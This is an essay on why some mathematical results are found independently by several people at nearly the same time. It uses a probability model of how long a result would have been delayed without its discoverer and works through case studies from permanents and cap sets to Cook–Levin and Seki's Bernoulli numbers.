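A change in American patent practice was something like an experiment with u. In 2000 the patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues, who found that earlier publication reduced later applications overlapping with pending ones by 5% to 15%. If inventors had been reading the new publications promptly, and the window had shrunk by half, the model would predict a fall of nearly half. Many inventors probably don't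 search the patent record at all, so earlier publication would hardly have changed what they knew. Mathematicians follow new preprints in their own fields far more closely, so arXiv should have had a stronger effect on them.

If coincidences remain common despite it, solving rates just after a tool appears must be high, or groups must be picking up hints before anything is public. Comparing the dates of finished drafts with the dates of talks, emails and visits could distinguish the two explanations. Drafts should be scattered at random over the months after the tool appeared if high solving rates are the cause, but should cluster just after a rumour if hints are.

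### Calculating delay

Delay is how much later a result would have arrived without the person who found it. Let r be the joint solving rate of everyone else at the moment of the first proof. If r stays constant, the expected delay is

1/r,

and the chance that nobody else would have found the result within t years is e^(−rt). The rate of the group that succeeded doesn't enter the formula. A group may work ten times faster than any rival and still bring a theorem forward by only a year, if the rivals together would have needed a year.

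Clancy makes a similar calculation from the surveys of scientists. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 or 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is between 54 and 67%, and the expected delay is roughly 33 to 50 years. If it is 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for important ideas, the chance that nobody does falls to 12% and the expected delay to roughly ten years.

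When the rate changes over time, the chance that nobody has found the result after t years is e^(−R), where R is the rate summed over those years. The expected delay is the area under the curve of that chance against t. If the four remaining groups keep their joint rate of 0.032, the expected delay is 31 years. If a tool that raises the rate to 0.8 is certain to arrive in ten years, the expected delay falls to about nine and a half. A proof that doesn't need the tool therefore saves at most slightly more than the time until the tool would have arrived. Clancy points out that the rate can also fall as a field moves on. If it halved every ten years from 0.032, there would be a 63% chance that nobody would ever find the result.

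The rate is also uncertain, and the first proof is evidence about it. Choi, in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, noted that a firm can gain from a rival's success, because that success may be a sign that the project is easier than it seemed. Suppose a new conjecture is equally likely to be easy, with a joint rate of 0.2 a year, or hard, with a rate of 0.01. If someone proves it after two years, the chance that it was easy rises to 93%. If the first proof takes thirty years, the chance falls to 6%, unless a new tool has appeared in the meantime.

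A second proof within a few months is stronger evidence about the rate than the absence of one. In the mixture above, a second proof within six months raises the chance that the theorem was unlocked from 20% to 84%, while six months without one lowers it only to 15%. So the lack of a second proof is weak evidence that the first author saved anyone much time.

The model is easier to apply to conjectures than to frameworks such as calculus. Regan's waiting time starts when somebody formulates the problem, but nobody posed inventing calculus as a problem. One can still ask what r was for a framework, but there is no list of the people who were trying to develop it.

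### What the model leaves out

The formulas assume that each group's chance of finding a proof is independent of the others'. A reader called Markk objected that the people in Lipton's pairs belonged to one scientific community and had read the same journals, even across the Iron Curtain. People with the same training tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same ones. If all five groups try the same approach, they will finish close together if it works, and none will finish if it doesn't. Adding a sixth group with the same training shortens the expected delay much less than adding its rate to the others' would suggest.

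Secrecy makes r hard to observe. A group that tells nobody about its work still shortens the delay, but a historian who finds no trace of it will set r too low. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms can hide a first-stage success. In the model, a rival can benefit from that success only when it comes soon after the race begins. Mathematicians who hide a key lemma while they look for the rest of the proof also lengthen u, since a rival can go on working independently until they reveal it.

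The model also fixes the number of groups, while in reality people join and leave. Bergstrom and colleagues give an example with three scholars, Alice, Bob and Carol, who are deciding whether to work on an ancient inscription. Their solving rates would be 2, 1 and 0.8 per unit of time. Because starting takes time, the race is worth entering for Alice and Bob, but not for Carol if they both enter. If Alice is removed, the formula uses only Bob's rate and gives an expected time to a solution of 1. But if Alice had never taken part, Carol would have found it worthwhile to join Bob, and the expected time would have been about 0.56. So 1/r can overstate the delay for a famous problem, where many able people stay away because someone stronger is already working on it.

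The formula gives someone who has worked on a problem for ten years the same chance of solving it each year as when they started, even though they may have run out of ideas. Bergstrom and colleagues show that publishing partial results can also drive people away, because some will collect the credit for the easy stages and leave the hard one to others.

A new tool can change these rates quickly. In 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers said that the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro had twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on.

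## Why some open conjectures are proved twice and others once

Famous conjectures are not always proved twice, even though everyone working on one is trying to prove the same statement. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture were as famous as any, yet each had one prover, while several less famous conjectures had two within months or even days. Whitty tentatively suggests that unlocking ideas stimulate simultaneous proofs and big machinery deters them. This might explain the difference, but he doesn't compare dates. For the better-documented cases, one can ask when the tool appeared, who used it, and how far apart the proofs were.

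### The permanent conjecture

The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products. In 1926 Bartel van der Waerden asked how small the permanent can be if no number is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The conjecture named after him is that the minimum for an n × n table is n!/n^n, and that only the table with 1/n in every place attains it. A 2 × 2 table of this kind has a and 1 − a in its first row and the same numbers reversed in its second, so its permanent is a² + (1 − a)². This is smallest when a = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, as the conjecture predicts.

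Larger tables are much harder. Theorem of the Day's *van der Waerden's Conjecture* quotes Richard Brualdi, who wrote that van der Waerden asked his question and then "quietly walked away". Marvin Marcus and Morris Newman took it up in 1959 and proved the conjecture assuming that the minimum occurs at a table without zeros. In 1971 David London proved that if one deletes a row and a column from any table with the smallest permanent, the permanent of what remains is at least as large as the original permanent. By 1978 Thøger Bang and Shmuel Friedland had shown that the permanent is never below e^(−n). For a 10 × 10 table that is about an eighth of the conjectured minimum.

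The other ingredient came from geometry. Werner Fenchel announced in 1936, and A. D. Alexandrov proved in 1937 and 1938, an inequality about mixed volumes, which measure how the volumes of several convex bodies combine. If the bodies are boxes with parallel sides, as *On a Problem of Gromov about Generalizing Alexandrov-Fenchel Inequality* (2011) explains, their mixed volume is the permanent of the table of side lengths, divided by n!. The geometric inequality therefore gives one about permanents. Let B stand for n − 2 columns of non-negative numbers, and let x and y be two more such columns. Then

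per(B, x, y)² ≥ per(B, x, x) · per(B, y, y).

Schrijver shows in *Bounds on Permanents, and the Number of 1-Factors and 1-Factorizations* how the conjecture follows. Suppose (B, x, y) has the smallest possible permanent, m, and is the most even of all the tables with that permanent. London's result implies that per(B, x, x) and per(B, y, y) are both at least m. By the inequality their product is at most m², so both equal m. Replacing x and y by their average therefore keeps the permanent at m, but makes the entries more even unless x and y are already equal. Since no table with permanent m is more even than (B, x, y), x and y must be equal. They could be any two columns, so all the columns are equal and every entry is 1/n.

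Two Soviet mathematicians completed proofs of the van der Waerden conjecture within about eighteen months of each other. Georgy Egorychev worked at a physics institute in Siberia. His *Proof of the van der Waerden Conjecture for Permanents* takes the geometric inequality directly from Alexandrov's 1938 paper and combines it with London's result. Dmitry Falikman worked at a Ukrainian institute for automated planning in the construction industry. His *Proof of the van der Waerden Conjecture Regarding the Permanent* cites three works, none of them by Alexandrov, Fenchel or London. Falikman adds a penalty to the permanent, a small number ε divided by the product of all the entries. The penalty grows very large as any entry approaches zero, so the minimum must occur at a table without zeros. He proves that every entry of this table is 1/n, then lets ε go to zero. The key step needs a special case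 of the geometric inequality, which he proves from scratch by induction.

Whitty remarks that both men used the Alexandrov–Fenchel inequality. This is mathematically right, but Falikman seems to have found the part he needed for himself. The inequality also cannot explain the timing, because it had been in print for four decades when he submitted his paper. The two men also had Marcus and Newman's paper in common, but that was twenty years old. Growing interest seems a more likely explanation. Schrijver describes a stream of research over the preceding twenty years, and the American combinatorialist Richard Stanley was applying the same inequality to other counting problems by 1981.

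The two proofs of the van der Waerden conjecture were less simultaneous than they look. Falikman submitted his paper on 14 May 1979, but the journal didn't print it until June 1981. That delay left more than two years in which someone could have found a second proof independently. Egorychev had a preprint in 1980 and submitted his journal article on 24 November that year. Accounts disagree about the order. Schrijver dates Falikman's proof to 1979 and Egorychev's to 1980, while Theorem of the Day gives 1980 for Egorychev and 1981 for Falikman. The subtitle of van Lint's *The van der Waerden conjecture* (1982), "two proofs in one year", is true of the year in which the journals printed both proofs.

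Falikman and Egorychev both proved the lower bound, but Falikman showed only that no other table without zeros attains it, while Egorychev showed that no other table attains it at all. The Hungarian Béla Gyires may have proved the theorem too. According to Theorem of the Day, he had "essentially" done so by more elementary methods in 1977, and *In memory of Béla Gyires* (2002) credits him with an elementary proof of the bound. If his argument was complete, most of the field seems to have overlooked it.

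Two neighbouring conjectures about permanents show how the difficulty of a proof can affect whether it is found twice. In 1968 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi conjectured that the permanent of an n × n table of non-negative whole numbers, with every row and column adding up to the same k, grows at least exponentially with n if k is at least 3. Schrijver reports that Marc Voorhoeve proved this in 1978, and that Bang and Friedland proved it independently with their e^(−n) bound. Voorhoeve used a different method, induction, and found the best possible rate for k = 3, (4/3)^n. Schrijver and Leslie Valiant then conjectured the best rate for every k. Their conjecture was just as precise and came from the same small field, but it remained open until Schrijver proved it alone in 1998. *On Leonid Gurvits's Proof for Permanents* calls Voorhoeve's argument short and elegant, and says that Schrijver's proof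 required "frightening technicalities". Gurvits later found a much simpler proof, but until then the available method was so laborious that a second person was unlikely to finish it in the same year.

### Small and large gaps between primes

Primes near a large number x are about log x apart on average. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart. A weaker conjecture, also long open, is that for some fixed number H, infinitely many pairs differ by at most H.

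Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım made the decisive advance in 2005, after what Whitty describes as a stalemate of almost twenty years. They proved that some gaps are an arbitrarily small fraction of the average, and that H would exist if one could prove a little more about how evenly primes divide among remainders. In the 1960s, Enrico Bombieri and A. I. Vinogradov had proved, roughly, that the primes up to x are evenly spread among the possible remainders for most divisors up to about x^(1/2). Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım needed the same result for divisors up to x^c, for some fixed c greater than 1/2.

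Yitang Zhang, a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, did this in a restricted form, for divisors that have no large prime factors. He submitted his paper in April 2013, and the news spread in May. He obtained H = 70 million. Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already shown that such a restricted form would be enough, so it was publicly known which step was missing. That step was very hard, and no one else is known to have been close to completing it.

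In November 2013 James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, found another proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a bounded distance, and lowered the bound to 600. To look for primes in clusters of nearby numbers, Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had given each cluster a weight that depended on the divisors of the product of its members. Maynard let the weight depend on the divisors of each member separately. This improved the method enough that he needed only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem from the 1960s, not Zhang's extension of it. He could also find clusters of any number of primes within a bounded distance. Terence Tao found essentially the same method at about the same time.

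Whitty calls Zhang's and Maynard's advances independent, which is a fair description of their methods. But Maynard finished six months after Zhang's theorem had become international news, so the two are not simultaneous proofs by the definition used here, though Maynard's and Tao's are. Tao was by then leading a Polymath project that improved Zhang's bound, so Zhang's theorem had at least drawn his attention to the problem. If Maynard would have continued regardless, Zhang's work brought the proof that H exists forward by about half a year, and Maynard's work brought his method forward by weeks, because Tao found it too.

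The following year produced an even closer tie, over unusually large gaps between primes. In 1938 Robert Rankin had proved that some gaps exceed the average by a certain slowly growing factor. For the next 76 years people could improve only the constant in that factor. Erdős offered $10,000, his largest prize, for a proof that the constant could be as large as one likes. In August 2014 Maynard posted one proof, and Tao, Kevin Ford, Ben Green and Sergei Konyagin posted another, within days of each other. Maynard adapted his new method for small gaps. The other four used theorems about patterns such as evenly spaced primes, which Green and Tao had been developing for some years. *Examples of simultaneous independent breakthroughs* (2019), a discussion thread among mathematicians, lists the pair as a recent example. The two sides used different, fairly new tools, each developed by people on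 the side that used it. A tie therefore does not require both sides to rely on the same result to make their proofs possible.

### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. The points are the 3^n lists of n numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic is done modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1, and three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every position. The card game Set is the case n = 4. Each of its 81 cards is a point, and the largest cap set has 20 cards.

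Mathematicians wanted to know whether the largest cap set grows nearly as fast as 3^n or like c^n for some c below 3. Roy Meshulam proved in 1995 that it has at most 2·3^n/n points, and Michael Bateman and Nets Katz improved this bound slightly in 2012. On 5 May 2016 Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach posted a short preprint about a related problem in which arithmetic is modulo 4. They used polynomials to obtain a bound with a base below 4. Within about two weeks Jordan Ellenberg, in Wisconsin, and Dion Gijswijt, in the Netherlands, had each adapted the idea to show that cap sets have at most about 2.756^n points.

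Let A be a cap set, and let −A be the set of negatives of its points. If a and b are different points of A, then a + b is not in −A, because otherwise A would contain a third point c with a + b + c = 0. Take a polynomial P in n variables that is zero at every point outside −A, has total degree at most d, and has no variable raised above the second power. Make a table with a row and a column for each point of A, and put P(a + b) in row a, column b. Every entry off the diagonal is zero, so the rank of the table (the number of independent rows) equals the number of nonzero entries on the diagonal, which is the number of points where P is not zero.

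Croot, Lev and Pach had noticed that such a table must have low rank. When P(x + y) is multiplied out, each term is a product of a part in x and a part in y. The degrees of the two parts add up to at most d, so at least one part has degree at most d/2. Let M(e) be the number of monomials (products of powers of the variables) of degree at most e. Grouping the terms by their low-degree part shows that the rank is at most 2M(d/2), so P is nonzero at no more than 2M(d/2) points.

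On the other hand, there are many polynomials to choose from. Those of degree at most d form a space of dimension M(d), and requiring P to be zero outside −A removes at most 3^n − |A| dimensions, where |A| is the number of points in A. A space of polynomials with D dimensions always contains one that is nonzero at D or more points. It follows that

|A| ≤ 3^n − M(d) + 2M(d/2).

If d is 4n/3, then 3^n − M(d) is the number of monomials of degree above 4n/3. Replacing every exponent e with 2 − e pairs these with the monomials of degree below 2n/3, so |A| is at most 3M(2n/3). An exponent chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2 averages 1, so most monomials have degree close to n. Those of degree 2n/3 or less become exponentially rare as n grows, numbering at most about 2.756^n. When n is 100, a cap set can contain at most 2% of all points by Meshulam's bound and at most about 0.06% by the new one.

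The cap set problem fits the unlocking hypothesis better than any other case. It was famous among combinatorialists, and a competent reader could master the new idea in an afternoon. Ellenberg and Gijswijt were independent only in the last step, since both relied on a public preprint by Croot, Lev and Pach. Without either of them, the bound would have arrived days later, but it might have taken years without the preprint, as there is no sign that anyone else was close to its lemma.

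### Hilbert's tenth problem over rings of integers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Mathematicians then asked the same question about larger systems of numbers. Adding a root of a polynomial, such as √2 or i = √−1, to the fractions gives a number field. Its ring of integers plays the same role in it that the whole numbers play in the fractions. Jan Denef and Leonard Lipshitz conjectured in the 1970s that polynomial equations can pick out the whole numbers inside every such ring. If they are right, no procedure exists for these rings either, because it would give one for the whole numbers.

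During the 2000s Bjorn Poonen, Alexandra Shlapentokh and others reduced this to a question about elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = (x − a)(x − b)(x − c), and one can add two points on it to get a third. Its rank over a field is the number of independent points that each produce infinitely many others. It would be enough to find, for suitable pairs of a smaller and a larger field, a curve whose rank is positive and the same over both. In 2010 Barry Mazur and Karl Rubin proved that such curves exist if a standard conjecture about elliptic curves is true. For the next fourteen years, specialists were fairly sure of the answer and knew which assumption they had to remove.

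Peter Koymans and Carlo Pagano removed it in a preprint of early December 2024. They enlarged a field K by adding i, and multiplied y² in the curve's equation by a number d, which gives a "twist" of the curve. The rank of the twist over the larger field is the sum of the ranks over K of the twists by d and −d. They needed the first rank to be positive and the second to be zero. The first is easy to make positive by choosing a number t and letting d = (t − a)(t − b)(t − c), so that the point with x = t and y = 1 lies on the twist. To make the second zero, they had to control which primes divide d. They used a result that grew out of Green and Tao's work on patterns in the primes and that Wataru Kai had recently extended to number fields.

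About two months later Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman posted a second proof, which used abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Two months is very little time to devise and write up such an argument, so the second group was almost certainly already well into its work in December. But they could have read the first paper before finishing theirs, and only dated drafts would show how much they had left to do when it appeared.

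The reduction to ranks had been available to everyone for more than a decade, and each group then developed its own way of controlling the rank. The reduction may have contributed to the simultaneous proofs mainly by moving the question from logic into a part of number theory where more people had been learning to control ranks.

### Fermat and Poincaré

A new result also opened the way to a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Gerhard Frey had suggested that a counterexample would produce an elliptic curve with impossible properties. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that such a curve would contradict the modularity conjecture, which says that every elliptic curve over the fractions corresponds to a modular form, a function with exceptional symmetries. After that, a proof of modularity for a large class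 of curves would also prove Fermat's theorem.

Andrew Wiles, at Princeton, began working on Fermat's Last Theorem as soon as he heard that Ken Ribet had shown it would follow from the modularity conjecture. He worked almost entirely in secret for seven years and announced a proof in June 1993. Referees found a gap, which he closed in September 1994 with his former student Richard Taylor. No one has since come forward with a nearly complete rival proof. Yoichi Miyaoka had announced a proof by a different route in 1988, but it failed.

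Ribet's theorem gave people a new reason to try to prove modularity but no new means of doing so. Most specialists thought a proof was out of reach, and Wiles had to combine several deep theories and add substantial ideas of his own. In the probability model, the theorem raised his solving rate and hardly anyone else's. After the gap in his proof came to light, none of the experts who knew his strategy from the lectures repaired it. This is only limited further evidence, because he had shown the full manuscript to only a few people, so few could try.

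The Poincaré conjecture says that any finite three-dimensional space without edges, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is topologically a three-dimensional sphere. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space as heat spreads through a metal bar. He hoped to smooth every such space into a recognisable form. But the flow can pinch a space until its curvature becomes infinite, and he could not rule out one troublesome kind of pinching. Grigori Perelman excluded it using a quantity similar to entropy in physics, and posted his proof in three preprints between November 2002 and July 2003.

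Gowers's point that Hamilton had made a second proof much more likely is harder to dismiss here than it would be for Fermat. Hamilton's programme had been public for twenty years, able geometers were pursuing it, and from 2000 there was a million-dollar prize. No one knows whether someone else would soon have found Perelman's quantity, and the way he published made it hard to find out. His first preprint, posted in November 2002, contained the main new ideas, so anyone close behind him could read them and could no longer finish independently.

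The last step of Perelman's proof did receive a second argument. His third preprint showed that the spaces in the conjecture vanish in finite time under the flow, which allowed him to skip the most difficult part of the second preprint. Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi posted a different argument for this step a few weeks later. They were answering a question Perelman had raised, and they relied heavily on his earlier preprints. Only Perelman had found the ideas in those preprints, but once they were public, he and another group could both reach the remaining step in one summer.

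### Difficult to prove and difficult to use

Whitty's best example of specialised theory preventing a simultaneous proof is Tom Fowler's 1998 proof of a conjecture about colouring networks. Stanley Fiorini and Robin Wilson made the conjecture at about the same time as Steve Fisk. Many people were studying colourings in the 1970s, and any of them might have thought of the question. But the proof needed Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theory of how to break networks into simpler pieces, in which Fowler's supervisor, Robin Thomas, was a leading expert. The full proof has never appeared outside Fowler's dissertation.

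Some of Whitty's own cases fit the hypothesis less well. Around 2003, three independent proofs appeared that the size of any smaller loop inside a finite Moufang loop divides the size of the whole. Moufang loops are like groups (systems with one operation, such as the rotations of a cube), except that the bracketing of a product can affect the result. All three proofs relied on Peter Kleidman's seventy-page 1987 classification. Few people would want to check those pages, but anyone can use the finished list.

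So the length of a theory matters less than whether outsiders can use its results without mastering it. The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, whose proof runs to many thousands of pages. According to Whitty, it put many problems about permutations within easy reach, and a small, well-coordinated circle solved the first of them. But Peter Cameron published an introductory survey within two years of the theorem that linked simple groups to permutations, which let more people join in. On this view, machinery delays competition until someone writes a usable account of it. Fowler's tool was different, because using it meant adapting the method at length to a new problem.

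Cameron also gives an example of a tool that arrived too early. Most of the linking theorem, the O'Nan–Scott theorem of 1979, was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. Cameron guesses that nobody pursued it because it had little use before the classification. Alexandrov's inequality had a similar history over a shorter period.

A fixed conjecture does not always draw a race. Fermat's Last Theorem was a fixed target for more than 350 years and drew many attempts, but no race to a correct proof. In the close ties, the remaining step was short enough for several groups to take with tools they already had or could learn quickly. The cap set problem is the clearest example. Large gaps between primes are another, since two groups had just built tools that could handle them. The proofs by Wiles and Perelman, and Schrijver's 1998 proof, contained long arguments that nobody else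 is known to have been ready to make. A race also requires people to believe the step is possible, and in 1986 few believed modularity could be proved.

These few famous cases can suggest conditions for repeated proof but can't measure them, especially since two of the conjectures proved once were included because they had one prover. Some conjectures have also been proved more than once with no obvious breakthrough just before. In John Conway's angel problem, for example, a chess-like piece called the angel, which has a long jump, tries to escape forever from an opponent who removes one square of an infinite board per turn. In 2006 four people independently proved by elementary arguments that an angel with a long enough jump can escape. Perhaps enough people had finally taken the puzzle seriously, which would make attention itself an unlocking event.

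### How a tie is settled

Ellenberg and Gijswijt combined their proofs into one five-page paper, which the *Annals of Mathematics* printed directly after the one by Croot, Lev and Pach. The same journal had printed the two papers on large prime gaps next to each other in 2016. By then, their five authors had written a joint paper with a stronger bound than either group had obtained. Tao let Maynard publish the method for small gaps under his own name, and both took part in the Polymath project that lowered H to 246 in 2014.

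Editors occasionally have to arrange the settlement themselves. In the autumn of 1984, a journal received four papers within a few days announcing the same new polynomial for telling knots apart. A polynomial that Vaughan Jones had just discovered had inspired all four groups. In a note reproduced by a reader of Lipton's blog post, the editors explained that by common consent "it was unproductive to try to assess priority". Referees had approved each paper, and the editors would gladly have printed any one of them on its own, but they published a single article with six authors. A disinterested mathematician wrote the introduction, and each group described its own approach in a separate section. The polynomial became known as HOMFLY, from the authors' initials. Józef Przytycki and Paweł Traczyk had found it independently in Poland, but their paper was slow to arrive. Some writers now add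 their initials too.

Prize committees tend to divide the credit. Egorychev and Falikman shared the Fulkerson Prize in 1982, though one had finished well before the other and their theorems were not identical. Two of the pairs on Lipton's list shared the Gödel Prize, in 1995 and 2010. The 2010 prize went to Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell, who had each found a method for finding nearly shortest routes through points in a plane. Mitchell's method came a few months later and was more complicated, and Arora's also worked in higher dimensions.

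Credit is harder to share with the person who supplied the tool for a proof. In 2010 the Clay Institute offered Perelman alone a million-dollar prize for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned it down, saying that he considered the contribution of Hamilton, who had introduced Ricci flow, no smaller than his own.

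## Results found again across borders, languages and decades

Most of the rivals in those ties read the same journals and could have learned of each other's work by email at any time. For much of history, though, news of a proof took years to reach other countries, or never did. In the probability model, slow news lengthens the independence window. Suppose one country's mathematicians have a joint solving rate of 0.02 a year for a theorem that has just been proved abroad. They have a 1% chance of proving it themselves before the news arrives if it takes six months, and a 63% chance if it takes fifty years.

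When two mathematical communities have no contact, the time between their discoveries of the same result suggests how long it would have been delayed without its first discoverer. This comes close to an experiment, because the second community works as though that person had never lived, but it is hard to show that the communities were really isolated.

### Cook and Levin

In May 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto presented a paper, *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, at a conference in Ohio. In 1973 Leonid Levin, of an institute for information transmission in Moscow, published a two-page paper in Russian on what he called universal search problems. Textbooks now credit both men with the theorem that deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true is NP-complete.

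NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether a traveller can visit every town on a road map exactly once, since anyone can check a proposed route. Another is satisfiability, the question of whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of values for the variables. A question is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly translate every other question in NP into it. The theorem is that satisfiability is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP.

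The proof uses only the program that checks answers to the question being translated. It starts with a table that has a row for each step of the program and a column for each cell of its memory. A program that runs for a thousand steps reaches at most about a thousand cells, so the table has at most about a million entries. For each entry and each symbol it might hold, the proof introduces a variable that is true if the symbol is there. It then uses these variables to write a formula that is true when every entry holds exactly one symbol, the top row contains the question followed by some proposed proof, each later entry follows from the few entries just above it according to the program's rules, and the bottom row shows that the program accepted the proposed proof. The ways of making this formula true therefore correspond to the valid proofs. The formula's length grows roughly as the square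 of the running time, so the translation is quick.

Cook and Levin used different definitions. Cook worked with tautologies, formulas that are true however the variables are set. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. In his version of a translation, a program may consult any number of times an imaginary device that recognises tautologies instantly. In 1972 Richard Karp narrowed this to converting one question into a single other question, and showed that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. Levin asked for the solution itself, not just whether one exists, so his translations also had to turn a solution of the new problem back into a solution of the old one. He listed six universal problems, and two of them, one about logical formulas and one about finding a copy of one network inside another, correspond closely to problems that Cook had treated.

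These differences hardly affect the mathematics. Cook's proof produces a single formula, so it also works for Karp's narrower definition. Anyone who can quickly decide whether a formula is satisfiable can also quickly find a solution. They set the first variable to true and check whether the rest can still be satisfied. If not, they set it to false, then go on to the next variable. With a hundred variables, this takes about a hundred checks. Whitty calls the two results "roughly equivalent", which seems fair for the theorem.

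Levin's paper, unlike Cook's, also gave a search method that nobody can beat by more than a fixed factor. The method runs every possible program at once, giving the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and checks whatever they print. If any program finds solutions quickly, this method does too, though the fixed factor may be astronomically large. The idea comes naturally to someone who thinks about lists of all programs, as Levin did. His teacher, Andrei Kolmogorov, had measured the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest program, an idea that Ray Solomonoff had reached earlier in the United States.

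Cook could not have read Levin's paper before writing his own, because it came out two years later. Levin submitted his in June 1972, a year after Cook presented his at a conference, so he could in principle have seen Cook's, but nothing suggests that he did. Soviet mathematicians had been studying brute-force search, which they called *perebor*, since the 1950s, and Levin had lectured on his result before publishing it. His definitions and his optimal search method also suggest that he worked independently.

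Without Cook, North America would have waited a few years at most for the theorem, if Whitty is right. Whitty notes that Jack Edmonds, who had been asking which problems have quick methods, was only about seventy miles from Cook, in Waterloo, and could have found it. Karp had been Cook's colleague at Berkeley until shortly before. Levin's paper would not have shortened the wait by much, because it gave almost no proofs and few Western computer scientists knew of it until the 1980s. Without Levin, Soviet researchers would have got the theorem from Cook.

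Nobody had posed the theorem as a conjecture. Each man had to define completeness before he had anything to prove, so they separately invented nearly the same definition as well as finding the same proof.

### Immerman and Szelepcsényi

One of Lipton's pairs concerned NL, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle by guessing, with only enough memory to hold a few numbers. A typical question is whether one can get from a point s to a point t in a network of one-way links. The computer guesses a route one step at a time and remembers only where it is now. If a route exists, some run of guesses finds it. In 1987 Neil Immerman, at Yale, and Róbert Szelepcsényi, a student in Bratislava, each proved that the opposite question, whether there is *no* route, is no harder. It looks much harder, because no single guess can show that every route fails.

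Their idea was to count the points that can be reached. Suppose you know that exactly 40 points lie within i steps of s. You go through every point in the network in order and guess whether it is one of the 40. Whenever you guess yes, you also guess a route of at most i steps from s to that point, check it, and add one to a tally if the route is valid. If the tally ends at 40, you have found all of them, and no other point can be reached within i steps. If it ends lower, you guessed wrong and discard the run. It can't end higher, because you count only points whose routes you have checked.

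The number for i + 1 steps then follows from the number for i. For each point v, the computer tours the whole network again in the same way and checks whether any of the 40 points within i steps is v or has a link to v. If the tally reaches 40 without finding one, v is not within i + 1 steps. The computer counts the points that are, starting with i = 0, when only s is in reach and the number is 1. It continues until i is one less than the number of points, by which time it has counted every point that can be reached. One last tour shows whether t is among them. The computer never stores more than a few numbers at once, and in a network of a million points each number takes only 20 binary digits.

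A version of the question had been open since the 1960s, and most people had expected the opposite answer. That may explain why an argument of about a page took so long to find, since few people look hard for a proof of something they think is false. It is less clear why Immerman and Szelepcsényi both found it in the same year. Neither needed a new tool, unlike the people who solved the cap set problem. But in 1987 Klaus-Jörn Lange, Birgit Jenner and Bernd Kirsig also showed that a hierarchy of classes built on NL had fewer levels than expected, and results like this may have changed people's minds about which answer to look for. Immerman came to the problem from logic and Szelepcsényi from automata theory, so each proof probably gave the other's colleagues the result only a few months sooner.

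### Seki and Bernoulli

Seventeenth-century Japan allowed almost no contact with Europe except through Dutch traders at Nagasaki, which makes it the best place to look for discoveries made in isolation. A mathematician in Japan and another in Europe both found the Bernoulli numbers.

The Bernoulli numbers appear in formulas for sums of powers. The sum of the first n whole numbers is n²/2 + n/2, and the sum of their squares is n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6. For fourth powers it is n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30. The last coefficients, 1/2, 1/6 and −1/30, are Bernoulli numbers, and the same sequence determines all the other coefficients. Johann Faulhaber published formulas containing these numbers in 1631 but did not single them out. Takakazu Seki made them explicit in a book published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli did so in one published in Switzerland in 1713.

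The one-year gap partly reflects when the books were printed. Bernoulli died in 1705 and Seki in 1708, so both had found the numbers at unknown dates before then. Whitty suggests that a family quarrel among the Bernoullis may have delayed the Swiss book. He also cites a study of possible contacts between the two cultures, which concluded that the discoveries were independent. It described the coincidence as all the more striking because the Bernoulli numbers are so specific and no general trend in mathematics had made them inevitable. Still, mathematicians in both traditions were already adding up powers, and anyone who works out enough of the formulas for these sums and looks for a pattern will find the same fractions.

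Srinivasa Ramanujan's first published paper, in 1911, stated without proof a rule that von Staudt and Clausen had given in 1840. Ramanujan was working in India with few books. The rule gives the denominators of the Bernoulli numbers in lowest terms. For a positive even number m, the denominator of the Bernoulli number B_m is the product of all primes p for which p − 1 divides m. If m is 4, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the denominator is 30.

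### Easier to find than to look up

Poor communication over time, like a closed border, can lead mathematicians to rediscover a result. Pappus of Alexandria, around AD 300, knew that the volume of a ring is the area of its cross-section times the distance the centre of the cross-section travels. Paul Guldin and others published the rule again in the seventeenth century. Historians have called this an independent discovery, but a Latin translation of Pappus had been in print since 1588, so Guldin could have read it.

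The semiregular tilings are a cleaner example. A semiregular tiling covers the plane with regular polygons of at least two kinds, arranged in the same order around every corner. A floor of octagons and small squares is one. The angles at each corner must add up to 360°, and a regular polygon with n sides has angles of 180° − 360°/n, so only 17 combinations of polygons fit around a corner. They give 21 arrangements, eleven of which extend over the whole plane with every corner alike. Three of those use a single kind of polygon, leaving eight semiregular tilings.

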